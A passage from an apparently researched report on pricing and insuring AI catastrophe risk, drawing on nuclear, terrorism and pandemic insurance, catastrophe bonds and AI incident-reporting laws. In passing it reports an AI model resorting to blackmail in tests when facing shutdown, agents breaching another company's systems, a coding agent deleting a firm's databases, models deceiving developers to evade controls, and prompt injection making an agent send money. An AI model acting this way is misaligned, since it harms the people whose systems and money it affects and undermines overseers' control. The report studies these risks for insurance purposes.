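GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, thought the NRC was making reasonable use of modelled risk estimates. But because there had been few accidents, it thought the NRC should not make the estimates the sole or main basis for its decisions.

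### A belief about frequency or a charge for uncertainty

The calculations from premiums assume that, after expenses, the whole premium covers expected losses. But insurers may also charge extra for taking on a risk they do not understand. If half of the money left after expenses were a charge for uncertainty, a premium that appears to imply a probability of 1 in 400 would reflect an estimate of 1 in 800.

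The 1973 premiums are good evidence of such a charge. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of cover and less for each further million, down to $1,000 once cover reached $40 million. The rate then stayed at $1,000 up to the limit of $95 million, although larger accidents should be less likely. Wood reports that the general manager of the pools explained this by saying that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 comes from this part of the scale, so it may reflect the minimum return insurers would accept more than any estimate of reactor risk.

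With the same minimum, the $500 million AI policy above would cost at least $500,000. Anyone who treated that whole premium as expected losses would infer a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, even if the insurer believed the chance was 1 in 6,700.

Chernick and colleagues thought any charge for uncertainty was probably small. A total loss at one plant would have cost the American insurers about $230 million after foreign reinsurers paid their share, or about 4% of the 1980 profits of the domestic property and casualty insurers they examined. They also noted that the 30% deducted for expenses might already include some reward for risk, since the property pool's expenses from 1957 to 1979 were only 16.5% of its premiums. They therefore made no separate deduction for uncertainty, but admitted they could not measure the charge.

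An insurer that sells cover willingly and expects to make money must think losses will be less frequent than the premium implies, so the premium still gives an upper limit on the insurer's own estimate. Wood makes this point about Denenberg's figure, noting that the insurers were taking a gamble that would make money only if the chance of a loss was below 1 in 1,700.

That gamble covered only a small part of the possible damage. When the Price-Anderson Act passed, private insurers would provide only $60 million of liability cover per plant. The government covered the next $500 million at low rates, and victims could not sue the plant's owner for anything beyond the combined $560 million. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that an extreme accident could cause $14 billion of property damage. Trout calls nuclear insurance profitable but notes that, after inflation, the pool has not substantially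 raised its maximum cover since 1957. Nuclear insurers may have priced their own share well without ever having to price the damage above it.

### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. Trout writes that insurers had hardly reacted to earlier attacks, even though these had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September then caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion.

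After the September 11 attacks, insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers had surely raised their estimate of the danger, but the increase also reflects the loss of much of the capital they would need to pay for another attack. Before the attacks, they had charged nothing extra for terrorism cover. That price is just as hard to interpret, since it suggests that they had made no estimate at all.

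Carpenter and colleagues point out that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001 and that it now has a thriving market. That is encouraging for AI, but the terrorism market depends on the government. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers have to offer terrorism cover to businesses and pay the first part of any losses, while the government pays most of the rest after an extreme attack.

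Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well, according to Trout. They had long used records of past epidemics to plan for a sudden rise in deaths, and European solvency rules required them to hold capital for one. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income suffered heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

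This second group knew that pandemics happen but overlooked the possibility that governments might close businesses for months and that judges might read their policies differently. An AI insurer could make the same mistake by modelling a cyberattack correctly but overlooking a property policy that would also have to pay for it.

### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but fail badly with "unknown unknowns". Known unknowns are risks that insurers recognise but cannot measure well, such as nuclear accidents, large cyberattacks and pandemic deaths. Unknown unknowns are risks they never considered, such as terrorism on the scale of the 2001 attacks or the effect of lockdowns on business insurance.

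This is partly true, since an insurer cannot charge for a risk it never thinks of. But it is difficult to classify a risk before the loss. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and about pandemics before 2020, yet Trout calls those losses unrecognised because of their scale or how they came about. If a badly priced risk can always be classed as unrecognised after the loss, no failure can count as evidence against the rule.

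The choice of cases also favours Trout's argument. Trout examines four kinds of risk, and none is a plainly recognised catastrophe that insurers priced badly, as the great city fires were. American fire insurers had known since at least 1835 that a whole district could burn, yet Chicago's fire of 1871 still bankrupted dozens of them. Recognising the danger was not enough to save those companies, though they had far less capital and worse data than modern insurers.

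Policy limits explain part of the success in the other cases, as Trout acknowledges for nuclear and cyber cover. An insurer that caps its payments at a sensible level can survive even if it badly misjudges the chance of disaster, so its survival is only weak evidence that it estimated that chance accurately.

Insurers have already recognised the general danger of an AI catastrophe. By Trout's rule, they should be able to price the parts of that danger they can describe. The rule gives no reason to think they can price a failure that nobody has identified.

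### Methods proposed for AI

Insurers and researchers have suggested several substitutes for an AI loss record, but none has yet been publicly tested against many real losses.

| Method | What it measures | Check against real losses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based cover | How often a system makes errors before deployment | Feasible soon after deployment, but specialist AI products had no published loss history in May 2026 |
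| Simulated tests | How often a system fails in staged situations | Feasible for common errors, with the same lack of published claims |
| Expert scenario exercises | What insurers think a given disaster would cost | None for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened |
| Catastrophe bonds | What investors want to be paid for taking the risk | None, because the proposed prices rest on assumptions |

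Performance-based cover is the easiest to check, because the policy covers the same thing that the test measures. For example, a provider might guarantee its customers that its system will miss no more than 3% of fraudulent payments, and back the guarantee with a policy such as Munich Re's aiSure. If the system misses 200 of 10,000 known frauds in a test, or 2%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a later rate above 3%. The greater danger is that criminals change their methods. The insurer can watch for this by measuring the error rate every month, although an error rate for fraud detection does not help it price a catastrophe.

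Scenario exercises are more relevant to catastrophes. Under the terrorism programme, the US Treasury describes one imaginary attack a year and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Total losses in one modelled attack on nuclear plants exceeded $240 billion.

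Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. Insurers may be able to estimate the cost of an AI-driven cyberattack or power failure fairly well, because they already cover similar damage from other causes. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so the idea is cheap to try. But the Treasury asks insurers to assume that the attack has happened, so an AI insurer would still need another source for the probability of an attack or failure.

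Close agreement between cost estimates does not show that they are right. Trout lists two estimates of insured American losses from a catastrophic cyberattack, $23.8 billion from a 2019 study and $30 billion from a 2023 one. They are similar even though one came from selected scenarios and the other from a model of a once-in-250-years loss. Neither has been tested against an actual attack of that size.

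### What the price of a catastrophe bond would show

A catastrophe bond moves the risk from insurers to investors. The investors put money into a fund and receive high interest (the coupon). If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which the fund uses to pay for the damage. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue them too. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average and would want four to six times that amount as a reward for the risk. The coupon would then be:

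2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less.

Traders could update the price daily, long before any claim arrived. But the probability of a disaster couldn't be read directly from the price, for the same reason that nuclear premiums are hard to interpret. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% if investors want a reward of twice the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself, and 2% if they want five times. AI Frontiers gives two to five times as the usual range for existing catastrophe bonds. It also points out that an AI disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares. Investors who own those shares would want a higher coupon because they would lose on both, while investors who had bet against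 the shares might accept a lower one. The coupon could therefore change even if everyone's view of AI safety stayed the same.

The bond would also need a precise trigger. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A technical trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might go off when there had been little harm. AI Frontiers concedes that real incidents would be the most convincing test of a trigger.

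### Test scores and loss rates

The main objection to any pricing based on tests is that a test score is not a loss rate. Zhu writes that AI developers' own evaluations "do not constitute actuarial loss experience", though they are evidence of how losses could happen.

If a chatbot gives wrong answers in 1% of test conversations and performs the same way with customers, it will give 10,000 wrong answers in a million conversations. If 0.3% of those lead to valid claims, as in the invented retailer's audit, the company will receive 30 claims. But if the testers chose questions that produce errors ten times as often as ordinary ones, it will receive only three. The company can discover this within a year by counting its claims.

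For rare failures, the gap is wider and takes much longer to close. Zhu mentions a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 resorted to blackmail when it faced being shut down. Suppose a model does this in 20% of such tests. The insurer also needs to know how often its customers' systems get into a similar situation. If one deployment in 10,000 does so each year, the annual rate of blackmail is 1 in 50,000, but if only one in 10 million does, it is 1 in 50 million. Because the testers created the situation on purpose, the insurer can't tell from their results which rate is closer to the real one.

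Trout replies that even a rough price can be useful. If premiums depended on size and industry, as many cyber premiums do, a developer that expanded quickly would pay more, which should discourage it from releasing products faster or more widely than is good for society. The insurer would have to encourage care through conditions rather than through the price, such as refusing cover to companies without certain protections against prompt injection.

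A premium's effect on activity depends on its size. AI Frontiers uses a premium of $10 million a year, partly because frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. A developer with that budget is unlikely to delay a product to save part of $10 million. Trout would require developers to buy much more cover than they do now, which would make the premium harder to ignore. But a larger premium also makes pricing errors more harmful, because an insurer could discourage useful products by guessing too high or make a dangerous product look safe by guessing too low.

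The claim that a rough price directs attention has better support. Nuclear insurers don't need a history of meltdowns to inspect each plant and add a surcharge where they find problems, and Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments. An insurer with $500 million at stake would likewise have good reason to ask a developer which people can stop an escaped agent, and to test whether those people do.

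## Getting more losses reported and shared

An insurer can use tests and scenarios to set a first price, but it needs real losses to check that price. Often somebody knows about a loss, such as the shop that refunded a customer or the developer that found a breach in its own logs, but has no duty or reason to tell an insurer. A few laws now require some companies to report AI failures, and insurers and researchers have proposed ways to collect many more reports.

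### Choices in designing a record

Anyone setting up a reporting system has to decide whether to make reporting compulsory, publish the reports and include near misses, and who should run the system. Each choice affects how many events the system records, how frankly people describe them and how useful the reports are for pricing.

| Choice | Completeness | Candour | Usefulness for pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
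| Mandatory | High above the legal threshold, if somebody checks | Low, since companies may write as little as the law allows | Good if the law asks for cost and exposure |
| Voluntary | Unknown | High if the system protects reporters | Good for causes, poor for frequency |
| Public | Lower, because reports invite lawsuits | Low | Any insurer can use and check it |
| Confidential | Higher | Higher | Depends on who has access |
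| Harms only | Misses most warnings of rare disasters | Fair, since victims may contradict a false account | Each record can have a cost |
| Near misses too | Wider, but hard for outsiders to check | Low without protection | Helps with causes and safeguards |
| Run by government | Can reach uninsured companies | Companies may fear penalties | Officials may not ask what an actuary needs |
| Run by insurers | Covers only their own customers | Customers may fear a refused claim | Cost and exposure are in the same files |

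A law can make a company file a report but can't easily make it explain what it did wrong. Victims can also use a public report to work out whom to sue. One compromise is to collect full records in confidence, publish them without names and let approved actuaries study the originals.

The best mix probably depends on the kind of loss. Chatbot errors are common and each one costs little, so retailers could pool their refund records voluntarily and ignore near misses. The police and insurers that cover crime already collect reports of payment fraud, and could add a question about how the victim knows AI was involved.

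The law probably needs to require frontier developers to report near misses, because outsiders may never notice them. Trout and colleagues support voluntary reporting in general but doubt that anyone could persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation.

### What each record should contain

Trout and colleagues list the fields that a shared AI incident database should have, including the model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause, and the start and end dates. Their list is preliminary and has no separate field for exposure or for the safeguards in place at the time. An actuary needs exposure data to calculate loss frequency, and safeguard data to learn which safeguards to require. The record below is invented and includes both fields.

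| Field | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Record and fault number | Record 417, fault 12 |
| Dates | Fault began 3 March 2026, noticed 19 March, reported 24 March, claim closed 30 June |
| System and version | Customer-service chatbot, version 4.2, using a model released on 10 February |
| Use | Answers questions about returns but can't issue refunds |
| Role of AI | Cause of the loss |
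| Cause | An update replaced the current returns policy with an old one |
| Cost | $12,600 in refunds to 140 customers and $2,400 in staff time |
| Insurance payment | $5,000, after a $10,000 deductible |
| Exposure | 60,000 conversations a month, about 32,000 of them during the fault |
| Safeguards | Staff checked 50 answers a week, but nobody tested the chatbot after updates |

The insurer's accounts might show only the $5,000 payment, a third of the loss. An actuary can see from the fault number that all 140 refunds had one cause. If other shops using the same chatbot had the same problem, their records would have the same fault number.

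A file of losses leaves out the companies that had none, so every participant would also have to report its total number of conversations, perhaps quarterly, even when it had nothing else to report. American boiler insurers had a similar arrangement by 1942.

### What the law already collects

Four sets of rules come closest to creating an official record of AI incidents, but two of them are not yet in force and a third will have little effect before late 2027.

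| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What insurers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual reports |
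| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Probably very little |
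| US cyber reporting rule (CIRCIA), not yet final | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No direct access under the proposal as described so far |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one when somebody tampers with or steals a model and the other when a developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth clearly covers near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in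 a test designed to provoke such deception.

Under this wording, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Nobody died or suffered a reported injury, and the damage appears to have been well below $1 billion. The breach would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes.

Schwarcz and Wolff welcome California's emphasis on reporting because it could help insurers and governments build better data sets. But the law requires very little information. The reporting form has to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to include the cost, the amount of use or the safeguards in place.

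State officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, among others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so insurers will have to rely on the anonymised annual reports, which Fisher Phillips expects to begin by 1 January 2027 (*California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). An incident could be a year old by the time it appears in one. With the six-month half-life used earlier, it would then count for a quarter as much as a new incident.

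New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The triggers and annual reports in the table come from the entry on the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in Kris Yotam's wiki, a weaker source than the law itself. The Department of Financial Services also supervises insurers, so it is well placed to ask for details that matter to them. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the new office running the scheme can accept federal rules as an alternative reporting standard. That could eventually spare developers from filing a different form in each state. Illinois also adopted a 72-hour deadline in July 2026, according to CSIS.

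The EU's reporting duty covers a wider range of harm, including death, serious property damage and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It could therefore apply to biased hiring software, which the American laws in the table do not target. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty should have little practical effect before those dates. Trout and colleagues note that providers of general-purpose models also have reporting duties, but that regulators will keep much of the data to themselves.

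CISA estimated that its proposed rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and a later target of September 2026. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still awaiting approval on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until it does, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

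CIRCIA's definition of an incident may leave out many AI losses. An incident must jeopardise information or a computer system "without lawful authority". The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's databases had valid credentials, so a similar case might not qualify. A deepfake video call can persuade an employee to send money without involving the company's systems. None of the four laws would normally cover a chatbot's mistake about refunds.

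### The proposal for a database at NIST

CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run an AI incident database. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, but a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The law would also set the threshold and deadline for reporting.

The voluntary track copies the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their own near misses to NASA, which removes identifying information. This lets pilots admit mistakes without reporting themselves directly to the FAA, which could penalize them. Filing a report also gives them some protection from penalties. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

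A company reporting an AI incident would get similar confidentiality and limited legal protection in return. CSIS argues that AI reports should be easier to share than cyber reports, since an attacker learns nothing useful from a report that a system made up a medical code. That is true of simple errors, but a report that hidden instructions on a web page had made an agent send money could help criminals if NIST published the details too early.

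The insurance industry, its academic critics, the Brussels think tank Bruegel and the state of Illinois all want more incident data, but they differ on how to get it. Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory reporting, Bruegel wants a public EU registry, and the Illinois law covers only frontier developers. CSIS nonetheless writes that all four have converged on the same recommendation.

### Why voluntary reports do not give a rate

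Companies may voluntarily report some kinds of AI failure much more often than others. CSIS is therefore too optimistic about the voluntary track when it expects actuaries to start estimating base rates once reports accumulate by sector and use. Suppose NIST receives 300 reports about coding agents and 100 about chatbots (invented figures). If companies report 30% of agent failures but only 2% of chatbot errors, the true totals are 1,000 and 5,000. The reports would make agents look like the larger problem, even though chatbots had five times as many failures.

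Better exposure data would not solve this. Airlines know how many flights they operate, but dividing near-miss reports by flights gives only the rate at which people file reports. The protection also affects who files, because a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than a pilot who only watched something dangerous happen.

Anonymity also makes it harder to estimate how many incidents are missing from both NIST's reports and insurers' claims records. The estimate depends on how many incidents appear in both, and these are harder to identify without company names. NIST could match the records itself before removing the names.

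NIST could estimate the rate of known AI losses by asking a random sample of companies to report their use of AI and every AI loss they know of. Companies with no losses would report too. If 500 companies reported 40 losses in a year, the rate would be eight per 100 company-years, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.7 to 10.9. The voluntary reports would then help explain why such losses happen.

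### Pooling records among insurers

Insurers can pool their data without waiting for a government database. In 2021, several large cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and gives them the analysis. PERILS, a Swiss company, collects insurers' figures on the property they cover and their losses from storms and other natural disasters, and uses them to estimate the total insured loss from each event. An AI pool would also need figures on both what insurers cover and what they lose.

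A data pool limited to insurance payments would still miss most of the losses. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Even at businesses with cyber insurance, it covers only 28% of the losses from the average breach. An AI pool should therefore include each loss in full, as in the sample record.

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed going further than CyberAcuView. Insurers and reinsurers would combine their private records with public incident reports in a common format, and add decades of claims from similar risks, such as professional negligence. Trout and colleagues also recommend a voluntary database at NIST and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Some of their reviewers warned that reports detailed enough to be useful in every industry could be too much work for the companies filing them. Trout and colleagues suggest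 recording general types of AI failure and leaving the specialist details to each industry's existing systems.

The most encouraging precedent Trout and colleagues give is from anaesthesia. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used them to write safety guidance. Doctors who followed it received discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that many people consider the project a major cause of the fall. Insurers and anaesthetists could learn from the claims what had gone wrong, but couldn't use them to calculate the death rate.

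### Why companies and insurers hold back

In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act gives insurers a partial exemption from federal competition law, which according to Trout and colleagues allows them to pool claims data. Agreeing on policy wording or minimum requirements is legally riskier, so Trout and colleagues think reinsurers, trade bodies or regulators should organise that work.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Trout and colleagues call anonymising the data "an eminently solvable engineering problem", and it probably is for thousands of retailers with chatbots. But there are so few frontier developers that anyone who follows the news could guess which one had lost control of agents during a hacking test, even if the record left out its name.

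Lawyers may also keep useful facts out of a record because plaintiffs could use them in court, as Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. Companies are already preparing for CIRCIA with this in mind. Mondaq advises them to consider practising their response under outside lawyers' direction, partly to help keep the discussions confidential. CSIS proposes protecting submitted reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. This should make companies more candid, but victims could lose useful evidence unless they can still obtain the original logs.

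Free riding is a problem even when sharing is legal and safe. Suppose one insurer has 400 AI claims and nine rivals have 20 each. If they pool all 580, the large insurer's weight under the square-root rule rises from 0.61 to 0.73, while each rival's rises from 0.14 to 0.73. The large insurer gains a little accuracy and gives up most of its advantage. It would do better if the others shared their claims and it kept its own private.

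Trout and colleagues reply that AI claims data goes out of date so quickly that keeping it secret is worth little. But old data is also worth less to the insurers receiving it. Trout's employer is a young company and would probably gain more from established insurers' records than it could contribute. Reinsurers may be able to make insurers share. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, who could refuse to cover any insurer that did not contribute its claims data.

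### What better reporting could add

Reporting is most useful for losses that somebody already knows about. In the earlier example, people traced 900 of 10,000 harms to an AI system, but insurers recorded only 45. If victims told companies about every traced harm, and companies had to report them all, the number of records would rise twentyfold to 900. The other 9,100 would still be missing, and finding them takes audits and tests.

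The jump to 900 records would come from the new duty, so insurers would have to start a new series from the date it took effect and wait several years to see a trend.

Compulsory reporting by frontier developers could reveal near misses sooner than in 2026, when some took months to become public. It could also show which safeguards had failed. But no reporting law can establish how likely a near miss was to become a catastrophe.
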